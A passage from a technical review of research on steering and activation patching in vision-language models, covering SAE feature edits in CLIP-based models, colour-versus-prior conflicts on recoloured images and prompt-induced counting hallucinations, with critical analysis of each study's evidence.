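The emotion vectors show why knowing that a vector came from text reveals so little. In the study by Xing and colleagues, the text-derived and image-derived vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31. If the model responded only to the image-derived direction, a text-derived vector with a cosine similarity of 0.25 would have about a quarter of the image-derived vector's effect. The measured effects were similar, so the two vectors probably have something else in common.

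Let r be the direction that later layers use, and let p and q be two other directions, with all three at right angles and of length 1. The image-derived vector i and the text-derived vector t could then be

i = 0.50r + 0.87p

t = 0.50r + 0.87q

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, but both push equally far along r. If p and q don't affect the answer, the vectors steer equally well even though they point in quite different directions.

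The shared direction r could represent how an angry face looks, or it could be a tendency to write "angry". A model might have that tendency both after reading a story about anger and while preparing to describe an angry face. Steering along r raises the probability of "angry" in either case. Xing and colleagues found that steering changed answers about gender on only 2 percent of images, but this doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because a push towards emotion words would also leave those answers unchanged.

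If steering with a text-derived vector works, the VLM still responds to a direction computed from text. If random vectors of the same size fail, the effect depends on the vector's direction, not only its size. Neither result shows that the effect bypasses the image, since the vector may carry visual information, or that the model sees better, since the vector may only favour certain words. Failure is also ambiguous, because the vector may have been too noisy or added at the wrong layer.

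The same doubt applies to an image-derived vector. After an image token has passed through several layers of the backbone, its hidden state may contain something close to the word "pizza" as well as what a pizza looks like. The average difference between the hidden states for pizza images and chicken images could then steer mainly through the word.

Removing directions is a more informative test than adding them because it can show whether the model relies on them. Xing and colleagues removed the span of their six emotion vectors and found that emotion recognition suffered much more than when they removed a random subspace of the same size. If removing directions computed only from stories made a model worse at recognising emotions in faces, that would be good evidence that its image processing normally depends on them.

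Adding a vector at only some image tokens could show whether it changes visual content or makes a word more likely. In the kitchen photograph, one could add the text-derived "red" vector only at the bowl's image tokens, then ask for the colours of the bowl and the sink. If the model called only the bowl red, and moving the vector to the sink reversed the answers, the text-derived vector would have changed the colour the model attributes to a particular object. If the model called both red wherever the vector was added, the vector would be acting more like the word. Neither Gan and colleagues nor Xing and colleagues could tell these outcomes apart, because their edits at image tokens covered the whole image.

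## Steering the vision encoder itself

An edit in the vision encoder changes the image features before any language layer can add word-like content to them. VTI's encoder vector is one such edit, but it comes from masked photographs and represents no particular concept, so it is hard to tell what it changes. Strengthening a single recognisable concept makes the effect easier to interpret.

### One feature turned up in CLIP

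Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, did this in LLaVA-1.5, whose vision encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They trained an SAE on the vectors that CLIP's layer 22 produces for ImageNet photographs. It approximates each vector v as a sum of a few features:

v ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + b

Here wⱼ is the direction of feature j, aⱼ is how active it is, and b is a constant. About 20 of the 65,536 features are active at a time. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the features come without names. Pach and colleagues identified features by looking at the photographs that activate them most. Feature 39, for example, responds to pencils.

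To steer, they set one feature k to a chosen value α at every image token and pass the reconstructed vectors on to the language model. Compared with an unedited reconstruction, each vector changes by

(α − aₖ) wₖ

When the image shows no pencil, aₖ is at or near zero, so the edit adds nearly the same vector at all 576 positions and cannot specify where a pencil is.

LLaVA-1.5 passes the output of layer 22, the edited layer, to its connector, so no later encoder layer processes the edited vectors. Although the edit is in the encoder, only the connector's two small layers lie between it and the backbone's input.

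### A love poem about pencils

Pach and colleagues gave the model a plain white image and the instruction "Write me a short love poem". The unsteered poem was about love and mentioned the colour white. As they increased α, the poem took on attributes of pencils, until it was entirely about pencils. In a similar test, steering features for polka dots, shipwrecks and rainbows changed the titles the model made up for scientific articles.

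They measured the effect by setting α to 100 and asking the model to say in exactly one word what the image shows. They then used CLIP to score the similarity between that word and the 16 photographs that most activate the steered feature.

| Image | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.211 | 0.263 |

For comparison, a photograph scores 0.283 on average with the name of its own class and 0.185 with a random class name. Steering therefore covers about half of the gap between these scores. Pach and colleagues report an improvement of about 22 percent over the unsteered score. The direction of the edit matters, because each answer is compared with photographs for its own feature, and a general disturbance could not move the answers towards a thousand different targets.

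The effect is almost the same with a real picture (0.052) as without one (0.047), as the independence claim predicts. But the comparison isn't clean, because the white-image test used 1,000 features and the photograph test used only ten. A value of 100 may also be strong enough to force the same word whatever the picture shows, which would hide any interaction between the steering and the picture.

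The location claim fails because the edit is in the vision encoder and uses a feature learned from photographs. But the edit works even when there is nothing to see, and it changes the poem much as adding "about a pencil" to the prompt would. Writing a poem doesn't require the model to report what a pencil looks like, how many there are or where they are, so the output can't show whether the backbone received a visual impression of pencils or just the concept.

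This distinction is even harder to draw because CLIP learned to match pictures with text, so its visual features may already be organised around things that captions mention. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) makes use of this by selecting features to edit based on those a word activates in CLIP's text encoder. Suppressing the features for an image's true label and boosting those for another moved a VLM's description towards the new label, and the effect grew with the number of features edited and the steering strength.

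An image generator could help separate the two kinds of content. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies steering in LLaVA and in UnCLIP, which turns CLIP's image features into a new picture. If turning up a pencil feature makes such a generator draw a pencil, the feature carries enough visual content to produce one without any text from a language backbone.

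*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) concludes from a blank-image test that its direction is grounded in the image, but the test shows only whether an effect needs a picture, not whether the vector's content is verbal or visual. The paper patched average hidden states into two VLMs and found effects of 0.156 and 0.168 on the original images, but within 0.04 of zero on a blank canvas. It argues that a direction dominated by linguistic priors would still have worked on the blank canvas. By the same reasoning, the pencil feature would be linguistic, although Pach and colleagues found it using only images.

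### Removing what is there

Suppressing a concept seems a better test of visual content than inserting one, because the object must already be in the picture. Pach and colleagues set the "knife" feature to negative values for a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries. The model first called the knives wooden utensils, then stopped mentioning them, but still described the board and the strawberries. With a "laptop" feature, the model first called the laptop a computer monitor, then left it out of the description. These answers could come from shifted word scores alone, as could the intermediate colours in the study by Gan and colleagues.

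In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared insertion with suppression on a larger scale, with random features as a control. They edited block 23 of the vision encoder in Qwen3-VL-4B. They used a second SAE to sort the features of the first into groups, such as truck and jeep under vehicle, and steered whole groups at once. Four language models judged the answers for ten concepts, with 100 photographs per concept.

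| Edit | Insertion succeeded | Suppression succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Random concepts | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Best single feature | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| Whole group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

Steering with random concepts inserted the target no more often than no steering did, but it removed the target in 12.4 percent of cases, probably by disturbing the image features in general. Subtracting the random results leaves a gain of about 60 percentage points for insertion and 28 for removal.

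Several things could make suppression harder. Features outside the edited group may still represent the object, and the rest of the scene may lead the backbone to mention it. Qwen3-VL's backbone also receives DeepStack features from earlier encoder blocks, which an edit at block 23 does not change. The colour swaps by Du and colleagues suggest that these features matter little in the larger Qwen3-VL models, but nobody seems to have checked this for suppressed objects.

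### Steering without a language backbone

CLIP can classify images without any language backbone, and this shows what an encoder edit can do by itself. It compares the image's embedding x with an embedding t for each class name and picks the most similar. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, steer x with a method called Visual Sparse Steering, which needs no labelled examples. For each image, it amplifies the active SAE features, decodes the result, and adds the change to x. They show that, before a final rescaling, this gives

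x + α(x − b) + αε

where b is close to the average embedding of the SAE's training images and ε is the SAE's reconstruction error. The edit moves each image further from the average, which they interpret as emphasising what is distinctive about it.

Accuracy rose on all three main datasets with both versions of CLIP, and a language backbone can't be responsible for any of the gains. They were 3.5 and 4.1 points on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), 0.9 and 1.1 on photographs of bird species, and 1.5 and 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet.

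The vector is different for every image, yet most of its effect on the choice of class may not be. Leaving out the reconstruction error and the final normalisation, and dividing by 1 + α, the score for a class with text embedding t becomes

x · t − [α/(1 + α)] b · t

The subtracted term depends on the average embedding and the class name but not on the image, so the edit applies a fixed penalty to each class. The penalty is largest for the classes that CLIP scores highest on an average picture. This is the many-class version of a constant shift in the yes/no margin.

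Chatzoudis and colleagues argue that steering does more than shift predictions uniformly across classes, because it mainly helps with similar-looking ones. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy on tractors from 55 to 80 percent, most often by correcting tractors misclassified as "lawn mower". But a larger penalty for "lawn mower" than for "tractor" would do the same. Subtracting b · t directly, without an SAE, would show how much the sparse features add.

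Only the reconstruction error can still vary with the image, and the method is unreliable when that error is large. A single SAE trained on all three datasets reconstructed the bird photographs poorly, and steering lowered accuracy on them by 3.0 and 5.8 points. The researchers therefore propose switching steering off for any image with a large reconstruction error.

### Language features on image tokens

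In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) train a VLM in which the language model's SAE features also describe image tokens. They do this because SAE features from language models often come with published labels, whereas visual features have to be identified from pictures. Their method, VISTA, is unrelated to the VISTA of Li and colleagues.

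The vision encoder and the language model stay frozen, and only the connector learns. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training includes

average of ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

where e is an image token's hidden state and the SAE is one trained on text alone. The average runs over the first five backbone layers. The loss is small when text features can reconstruct the image tokens. With DINOv2, a vision encoder that learned from images without captions, and the language model Gemma-2-2B, the most active text features matched something in the picture about three times as often as without this loss.

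Kravets and colleagues then steer the model by subtracting the direction of a text feature such as "cat", or adding one such as "dog", at the image tokens inside the object's bounding box. They do this in the first three backbone layers of the Gemma models and the first two of Llama-3.1-8B. They compare their method with ones that edit the vision encoder, but they make their own edit in the language backbone.

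The test used 100 photographs, with a language model as judge. An answer scores 0 if the edit fails, 1 if it succeeds but the description gains an invented detail, and 2 if it succeeds with no invented detail. The table gives mean scores with Gemma-2-2B. PatchSAE, one of the baselines, uses an SAE trained on individual image patches.

| Features edited | Vision encoder | Tokens edited | Removal | Replacement |
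|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual, method of Pach and colleagues | CLIP | All | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| Visual, method of Pach and colleagues | CLIP | Object only | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Visual, PatchSAE | CLIP | Object only | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Text | DINOv2 | Object only | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Text | CLIP | Object only | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Text, connector trained without the SAE loss | DINOv2 | Object only | 0.22 | 0.06 |

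Steering with text features raised the score from 1.06 to 1.43 for removal and from 0.99 to 1.46 for replacement, gains of 35 and 47 percent over the strongest vision-only baselines. The removal gain comes from adding fewer invented details. The text features added one in 49 of 100 cases, compared with 84 for the visual baseline, while the two removed the object about equally often (96 and 95 cases).

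The best result also uses a different vision encoder from the baselines. When both kinds of edit use CLIP, the visual features score higher on both tasks, so the comparison does not show that editing the backbone works better than editing the encoder. The baseline may also be weaker than the original method by Pach and colleagues, who trained their steering SAE on randomly chosen tokens. Kravets and colleagues describe the baseline's SAE as trained on CLIP's global token, which summarises the whole image.

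Restricting the visual edit to the object's tokens raised the number of failures from 5 to 53 out of 100 removals. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to CLIP spreading information about an object over the whole image. In the model with CLIP, the token that most activated an object's text feature fell inside the object's bounding box 20 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for DINOv2. Editing only the cat's patches can therefore leave information about the cat in other tokens. When local edits worked, they caused less damage, and the number of removals without an invented detail rose from 11 to 24.

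The last row of the table shows that the same text directions had almost no effect when the connector had not been trained with the SAE loss, which limits what the study can show about ordinary VLMs. Text-derived vectors also failed at LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens. Training can make image tokens respond to language features, but they don't necessarily do so by default.

### Does the text-only comparison rule out linguistic hijacking?

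In an appendix, Kravets and colleagues try to show that their edit changes what the model perceives and does not simply hijack its language generation. They use one photograph, a cat on a couch, and the direction "minus cat, plus dog" in three settings:

- With the vector at the cat's image tokens, the model describes a dog sitting on a couch with a pillow.
- With the vector at text tokens and no image, it describes a dog running in a park.
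- With the vector at text tokens and the photograph present, it describes a dog playing in the grass with a cat next to it.

They call this direct causal evidence that the edit changes the perception of specific patches. The evidence is too weak to show that, partly because it consists of three sentences about one photograph, without any scores.

A failure in the second setting is uninformative because, without the photograph, the model has no information about the couch, whatever the vector does. In the third, the answer unsurprisingly still includes a cat, because the cat's image tokens are unchanged. The grass suggests that the vector was too strong where it was added, and the appendix does not report trying other strengths. The comparison does show that the same direction has different effects at text and image tokens.

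This result does not show that the effect at image tokens is perceptual. The successful answer is the original description with "cat" changed to "dog". At later text tokens, the model could produce that answer by using the "dog" feature from the edited patches as a label and taking the couch and pillow from the other patches. This is especially plausible because the training is meant to express image tokens in the language model's features. Such a label can be quite abstract. In another example from the study, Kravets and colleagues added "danger" at a dog's patches, and the model answered that the dog was not safe to approach, though danger has no fixed appearance.

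The results with different encoders are better evidence against a purely verbal effect. Replacement scores 0.18 with CLIP and 1.46 with DINOv2, although the language model and the method of choosing patches are the same. In the printed CLIP examples, the model usually still describes the original object. A general push towards the word "dog" should not depend so strongly on whether the encoder keeps the cat's features at the cat's position. However, the backbone may also attend less to the edited patches when the encoder is CLIP, which would block a verbal label as well as a visual change.

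### Ambiguous pictures

Ambiguous pictures can test whether a visual edit overrides the interpretation a model prefers. Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, used pictures such as the duck-rabbit and the drawing of a young or old woman. For each interpretation, Agate found 15 SAE features that distinguish unambiguous examples of it from unambiguous examples of the alternative, averaged their directions, and added the result at all patch tokens of CLIP's layer 22 in LLaVA-1.6-7B. As in the pencil experiment, LLaVA uses this layer's output as its visual input, so the edit comes before the connector and the backbone.

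Without steering, the model's captions described 11 of the 12 duck-rabbits as ducks. Steering towards the rabbit at the highest strength produced rabbit captions in 33.3 percent of cases. For the young/old woman, steering in either direction produced no captions that mentioned the intended age. Agate concludes that the choice between interpretations happens after the vision encoder.

The rate of 33.3 percent is only four captions out of 12, and two of these pictures already counted as rabbits at the lowest strength, one thirty-second of the highest. Agate uses one caption per picture at each strength and leaves a comparison with random features to later work. In a third group, pictures with hidden faces, steering towards the face raised the number of face captions from three to six out of ten. Steering towards the background produced at most five background captions, the same number as without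 steering.

Agate's argument also requires the encoder to represent both interpretations of an ambiguous picture. Agate counts an interpretation as present if its features are more active than their median on unambiguous pictures of the other interpretation. By this standard, half of plain duck pictures would count as containing a rabbit. All 12 duck-rabbits and seven of the eight young/old pictures passed for both interpretations, more than expected by chance, but the test doesn't show that the two interpretations were about equally strong.

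The prompt for the young/old woman did not ask about age, and the unsteered captions did not mention it, so "a woman's face" would still be a correct description if the edit had made her look older. This is a simpler explanation for the failure than the backbone overriding the image. The edit did reach the language model, since the captions changed in other ways. At the highest strength, one described an exaggerated eyelash and a hair accessory resembling a feather.

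In a separate test without steering, Agate took ten pictures whose neutral captions had avoided choosing an interpretation and asked the model a direct question with two options about each. The model chose an interpretation for all ten, including young/old drawings. The encoder's output before the question was the same as for the captions, so the wording determined whether the backbone reported an interpretation. Agate did not combine this question with steering. If steering towards "old" had changed the answer to "Is this a young or an old woman?", the edit would have succeeded even though the captions did not show it.

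The backbone therefore limits the effect of visual edits, at least by filtering which image information reaches the answer. An unchanged caption is poor evidence that the image features are unchanged. There is less evidence that the backbone actively restores its usual interpretation, because the model would also still describe most duck-rabbits as ducks if the steering vector were weak.

The backbone also contributes when steering removes an object. When Kravets and colleagues subtracted "cat" from the cat's patches, the model described a person on the couch in a white shirt and a red scarf. When they removed a bird in another photograph, the model described a fish hanging from the branch. They suggest that subtraction leaves a gap in the image information, which the language model fills with something plausible. A language prior is unlikely to predict a fish on a branch, so the altered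 features probably contributed as well.

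## Where the model chooses between the image and what it expects

A picture of a blue banana conflicts with what a model has learned about bananas. If the model calls the banana yellow, it may have failed to register the blue, or it may have registered the blue but answered from expectation anyway. In the second case, steering could correct the answer by giving the visual evidence more influence, without adding new visual content.

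In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact, a dataset of such pictures. They took photographs, on white backgrounds, of objects that have a typical colour, and shifted the hue while keeping the texture and shading. Other pictures reverse the usual sizes, so that a fly is bigger than a strawberry. For each recoloured picture, they asked "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" The right answer is the colour shown for "this" and the usual colour for "most".

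The three models tested often followed the picture even when they shouldn't have. When asked about "this" object, they named the altered colour 82 to 84 percent of the time. When asked about "most" objects of that kind, they gave the usual colour for 84 to 87 percent of ordinary pictures but only 38 to 47 percent of recoloured ones. The language prior is evidently weaker here than the literature on hallucination suggests. This may be partly because one large object on a white background is much easier to see than the absence of a fork on a cluttered counter.

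### Encoding a colour and using it

A model encodes a colour if a probe can read that colour from its hidden states, and uses the colour if its answer depends on it. A model might fully encode the blue of a blue banana and still call the banana yellow.

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, looked for this choice in ten VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters. They used the logit lens to compare the scores of the seen colour and the usual colour at the last token of each layer. The seen colour began to score higher between 36 and 71 percent of the way through the backbone, depending on the model. In the final layer, it scored higher on 58 percent of pictures in InternVL2-8B and 96 percent in LLaVA-OneVision. Larger versions of the weaker models did better, with the share rising to 87 percent in InternVL2-26B, and from 75 to 96 percent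 between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2-VL.

They then compared the pictures on which the seen colour won with those on which it lost. A tenth of the way through the backbone, linear probes already detected the altered colour with an AUC of at least 0.86. Their average confidence was almost the same for both groups of pictures, differing by at most 0.022 in any of the seven models probed. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also measured the distance between a model's hidden states for the altered and original versions of a picture. This distance barely predicted which colour would win, with an AUC of 0.528.

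LLaVA-1.5-7B, which much of the steering research uses, is a partial exception. Its hidden states differed 20 percent more on the pictures it got right, so weaker encoding may explain some of its errors, though the comparison included only 33 errors. In the 13B version, the hidden states differed more on the pictures it got wrong. The study also acknowledges that its probes may have picked up something correlated with the colour. Traces of the recolouring are one possibility.

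The study also reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between a model's success rate and the average gap between the two colours' final scores. This correlation is almost guaranteed, because an answer counts as a success when the gap is positive. The comparison of individual pictures is much better evidence that the errors happen after encoding.

### Copying hidden states from one run to another

Probes can't show whether the model uses what they detect. Activation patching tests this by changing the hidden states and watching the answer:

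1. Run the model on the yellow banana and store its hidden states.
2. Run it on the blue banana with the same question.
3. At one layer of this second run, replace the hidden states at chosen positions with the stored ones, and let the remaining layers continue.

If replacing the states changes the answer from "blue" to "yellow", those states carried information that determines which of the two the model gives. Replacing them is a form of steering that uses the difference between two runs as the vector, like the colour swaps by Du and colleagues.

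Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched nine models on 100 pictures each. In their published examples, they patched layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2-VL, slightly before the average layer at which the seen colour becomes the leading answer. For four of the models, the table shows how many of the 100 answers switched from the seen colour to the usual one.

| Model | All positions | Image tokens only | Text tokens only |
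|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

Across all nine models, patching every position switched 60 to 84 percent of answers. Patching only the image tokens switched 51 to 84 percent, compared with 0 to 2 percent for only the text tokens and 0 to 1 percent for only the last token.

Patching every position at any layer makes the model give the yellow-banana run's answer, because the later layers compute the answer only from the hidden states copied from that run. The figure of 60 to 84 percent therefore only measures how often a model names the altered colour for one picture and the usual colour for the other. None of the 900 patched runs switched from the usual colour to the seen one, which Nooralahzadeh and colleagues take as a sign that the layer's influence runs in one direction. But such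 a switch would require a model to call the blue banana yellow and the yellow banana blue.

In the LLaVA models, patching only the image tokens reproduces almost the whole effect of patching every position, so the later layers must still be getting the colour from the image tokens. Patching only the text tokens has almost no effect, but this doesn't show that they hold no colour information, because later layers can still read the blue from the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching only the image tokens produced 25 fewer switches than patching every position, which shows that text tokens can hold some of the colour information.

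These results also provide little evidence about the relative influence of vision and language. The word "banana" and the weights that link it to yellow are the same in both runs, so this experiment could not have detected their influence, however strong.

### Changing the question instead of the picture

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, used the same dataset but kept the picture the same and changed the question. For a picture of a blue strawberry, they asked either what colour the strawberry is "here" or what colour a strawberry is "usually", and copied activations between the two runs at the last token only. They tested five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, using only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 of the 467 pictures per model.

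Let D be the score of the usual colour minus the score of the seen colour. The restoration score measures how much of the difference between the two runs a patch transfers:

R = (D_patched − D_recipient) / (D_donor − D_recipient)

In an invented example, D is 2 for "usually" and −4 for "here". Patching from the "here" run into the "usually" run with R = 0.5 moves D from 2 to −1, which changes the answer from red to blue. Patching in the other direction with the same R moves D from −4 to −1, and the answer stays blue. Patches that transfer the same amount of information can therefore change very different numbers of answers.

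Most of the restoration built up over 7 to 16 layers in the second half of the network. Patching attention heads one at a time then singled out 2.5 to 4.8 percent of them. Lietzow and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the heads that promoted the transferred answer, which changed 68 to 96 percent of the "usually" answers but only 0.8 to 7.5 percent of the "here" answers. They conclude that a model's answer follows the image by default, and follows stored knowledge only if these heads override the image.

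Some of the late heads seem to write the answer directly. Lietzow and colleagues took the difference in such a head's output between the two questions and converted it into words. The seen colour was among the top 20 words in over 80 percent of cases. Most of the other heads showed no colour word at all, but removing them had an effect, so they probably control what later components pass on. The heads are not specific to colour, since a repeat of the analysis on other odd pictures, such as a snowplough clearing sand, found most of the same ones, though with only 17 to 33 usable pictures per model.

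The difference between 68 to 96 percent and 0.8 to 7.5 percent may exaggerate the asymmetry. The models gave the usual colour for only 18 to 56 percent of recoloured pictures, so even their correct "usually" answers probably had small margins, and any disturbance would change them more easily. This can't be the whole explanation, because the restoration score accounts for the total difference and also rose earlier for patches from "here" into "usually" than for patches in the other direction.

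### Does patching only credit what differs?

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the last token hardly matters, while Lietzow and colleagues changed answers by patching only that token. The results probably differ because patching transfers only the difference between the two runs' hidden states, h(donor) − h(recipient), so it can't show the effect of anything the runs share. The two runs share the question in the first study and the picture in the second. In a model that reads the image before the question, patching the image tokens in the second study would do nothing, because their hidden states are identical in both runs.

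A simple model shows what each design leaves out. Let m be the score of "blue" minus the score of "yellow", and suppose that

m = w · v − p

where v is the visual evidence for blue over yellow, w is the weight the model gives to that evidence, and p is the prior's pull towards yellow. Let v be 4 for the blue banana and −4 for the yellow one, and let p be 3. The question sets the weight, with w = 1.5 for "here" and w = 0.5 for "usually". The model then answers "blue" for the blue banana here (m = 3) and "yellow" for bananas usually (m = −1).

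Swapping the pictures under the "here" question changes m by 1.5 × 8 = 12, and swapping the questions for the blue banana changes it by 1 × 4 = 4. Both changes would be the same whether p were 0 or 10, so neither experiment measures the strength of the prior. A large effect at image tokens therefore doesn't show that vision dominates, and a large effect of a few heads at the last token doesn't show that language does.

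Lietzow and colleagues ran another experiment that tests whether the choice of contrast fully explains the disagreement. They kept the question the same and changed the picture, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had done, but still patched only the last token. If the contrast were the full explanation, these patches should have failed, but they worked over a similar range of late layers.

The effect of patching must also depend on the layer. At the input, the last token is the same word in both runs and contains no information about the colour. After the final layer, the model computes its answer from the last token alone, so patching that token there must transfer the other run's answer completely. Between these points, information about the colour moves from the image tokens to the last token. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched before most of it had moved, which explains their last-token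 result and means that the studies do not disagree.

The heads the method finds still depend on the contrast. The table compares the effects of removing the heads found by changing the question and those found by changing the picture. Each cell gives the percentage of "usually" answers that changed, then the percentage of "here" answers that changed.

| Model | Heads found by changing the question | Heads found by changing the picture |
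|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 / 1.4 | 1.4 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 / 2.4 | 0.5 / 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 / 7.5 | 3.8 / 32.1 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 95.9 / 0.8 | 35.7 / 17.4 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 88.7 / 1.7 | 25.7 / 1.8 |

Lietzow and colleagues read the second column as support for their conclusion, since even 40.6 percent is well below 68. But in the Qwen and LLaVA models the asymmetry reverses. The heads found by changing the picture matter more for reporting what is there than for recalling what is usual, even though 61 percent of them had also turned up in the first search. One would expect this reversal if patching finds the components that carry whatever the experimenter varied. The visual route does seem hard to break, given the low numbers for "here" answers, perhaps because many heads carry the same information. Lietzow and colleagues propose crossing both questions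 with both pictures in one experiment, which would separate the effect of the conflict from the effects of the question and the picture.

### Steering towards the picture or towards memory

Golovanevsky and colleagues build their steering vector from the same contrast that Lietzow and colleagues use in their main experiment. They show the model a recoloured picture with each question and take the average difference at the last token, "this" minus "most". Adding this vector at the last token over several consecutive layers should make the model answer from the picture, and subtracting it should make it answer from memory. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched as intended.

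| Model | Colour, towards picture | Colour, towards memory | Size, towards picture | Size, towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 89.9 | 57.2 | 66.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.6 | 56.8 | 85.5 | 52.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 94.0 | 46.3 | 71.4 | 45.2 |

The abstract gives only the averages for steering towards the picture, which are 92.5 percent for colour and 74.6 percent for size. The averages for steering towards memory are 53.4 and 41.7 percent. Golovanevsky and colleagues steered only inputs that the model had answered wrongly, so these rates don't include right answers that the vector might spoil. The size results need particular caution. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that changing "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?" reduced agreement between a model's answers to about chance, so models may partly be reacting to keywords.

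The colour result is nevertheless some of the best evidence that an edit in the backbone can make an answer depend more on the image. The vector is an average over hundreds of objects with different altered colours, so it can't specify blue for the strawberry and orange for the elephant, and the colours have to come from the picture. Golovanevsky and colleagues built the vector by changing a few words and added it at a text position, but the independence claim still fails, as it did for the vector that made Qwen3-VL read comics in reverse. In the simple model above, the colour vector increases w.

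A model could increase w by attending more to the image. Changing "most" to "this" raised LLaVA-NeXT's attention to image tokens by 13 percent, and adding the vector raised it much more. But this doesn't seem necessary in every model. In the Qwen and LLaVA models that Lietzow and colleagues studied, the important heads moved about a fifth of their attention between image and text depending on the question. In PaliGemma2, the important heads hardly moved any, although removing them had just as large an effect. Those heads must pass on different information from the same image tokens.

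Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried steering, using a vector computed from pictures. They averaged the hidden states for recoloured pictures, subtracted the average for the originals, and added the difference at every position. In a second method, they steered with SAE features chosen by the same comparison. On 293 recoloured pictures, the better of the two methods raised accuracy from 86.0 to 88.1 percent for LLaVA-1.5, from 88.4 to 91.8 percent for Qwen2-VL and from 83.6 to 87.4 percent for InternVL2.

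These gains are only 6 to 11 pictures per model, but the models were already mostly right, so steering cut their errors by 15 to 29 percent. The study reports the best of five layers for each model, apparently chosen on the same 293 pictures, so the true gains may be smaller. In InternVL2, the simple vector corrected 16 answers but made 6 correct ones wrong. It worked best in layer 3 and had no effect in layer 19, which suggests that it has to act before the colour information moves away from the image tokens.

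This vector also averages over many colours, so it can't contain any particular one. It might encode something like "this object has an unusual colour", which would weaken the prior without strengthening the visual evidence. A model steered that way might call ordinary bananas something other than yellow. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report steering results only for recoloured pictures, where this error could not appear.

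The vector built from words changed most wrong answers, while the one built from pictures changed a minority of them. The two studies used different models, layers and scoring, so the effect sizes are not strictly comparable. Still, if making a model rely on the image required a vector derived from images, one would expect the opposite result.

### Copying a number from the prompt

The expectation that competes with the image can also come from the user. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) used pictures in which a model could count the objects correctly, then overstated the number in the prompt. For a picture of three waterlilies, the prompt might be "Describe the four waterlilies in the image". With two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number. With more than four, they gave the false number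 up to 80 or 90 percent of the time, and in one case a model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

To find the heads responsible, Rudman and colleagues replaced one head's output at a time with its average, which removes the head's information about the current input. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the model's answer from the false number to the true one, then removed the top three in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in the other two models. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. The table gives percentages of answers to the misleading prompts.

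| Model | False number, before | False number, random heads removed | False number, top heads removed | True number, before | True number, top heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

Accuracy on the plain question "How many?" hardly changed in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro and rose by four points in LLaVA-OneVision. Removing the same heads also reduced the copying of false colours by up to 94 percent.

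The heads belong to the language model. Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-OneVision have different vision encoders but the same Qwen2 backbone, and they share five of their top ten heads, including the top two. Two random sets of ten from the backbone's nearly 800 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. Many of the heads are in the first layer, where the text tokens can hold little information from the image.

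The location claim therefore holds for this edit, but the independence claim fails again. The true number differs from picture to picture, so once the edit removes the competing false number, the model must get the true one from the image. The edit adds no visual information and leaves intact the path from the image tokens to the answer.

Removing these heads changed accuracy on POPE by no more than one point. A POPE question mentions an object without claiming that it is in the image, so it contains no false statement to copy. Researchers therefore use "language prior" for at least two mechanisms, and blocking one may have no effect on the other. The heads that copy from the prompt are mostly in the early layers, whereas the heads that Lietzow and colleagues found for recalling usual colours are in the second half of the network.

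### Ordinary pictures and yes/no questions

Showing that a model has the right evidence but fails to use it is harder for object hallucination than for pictures of blue bananas, which are designed to conflict with what the model expects. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) examined errors on adversarial POPE questions in LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. In 68 to 91 percent of these errors, the logit lens showed the right answer as the top word in at least one middle layer, although the model then gave the wrong one.

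Zhang then tested whether this signal affects the output. Each patch took a hidden state at one position from a question that the model had answered correctly and whose right answer was the opposite one, and copied it into the failed run. The patches changed none of 50 answers to the right one in LLaVA-1.5, none of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL, and at most one of 50 at any layer and position in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the encoded answer isn't causally active.

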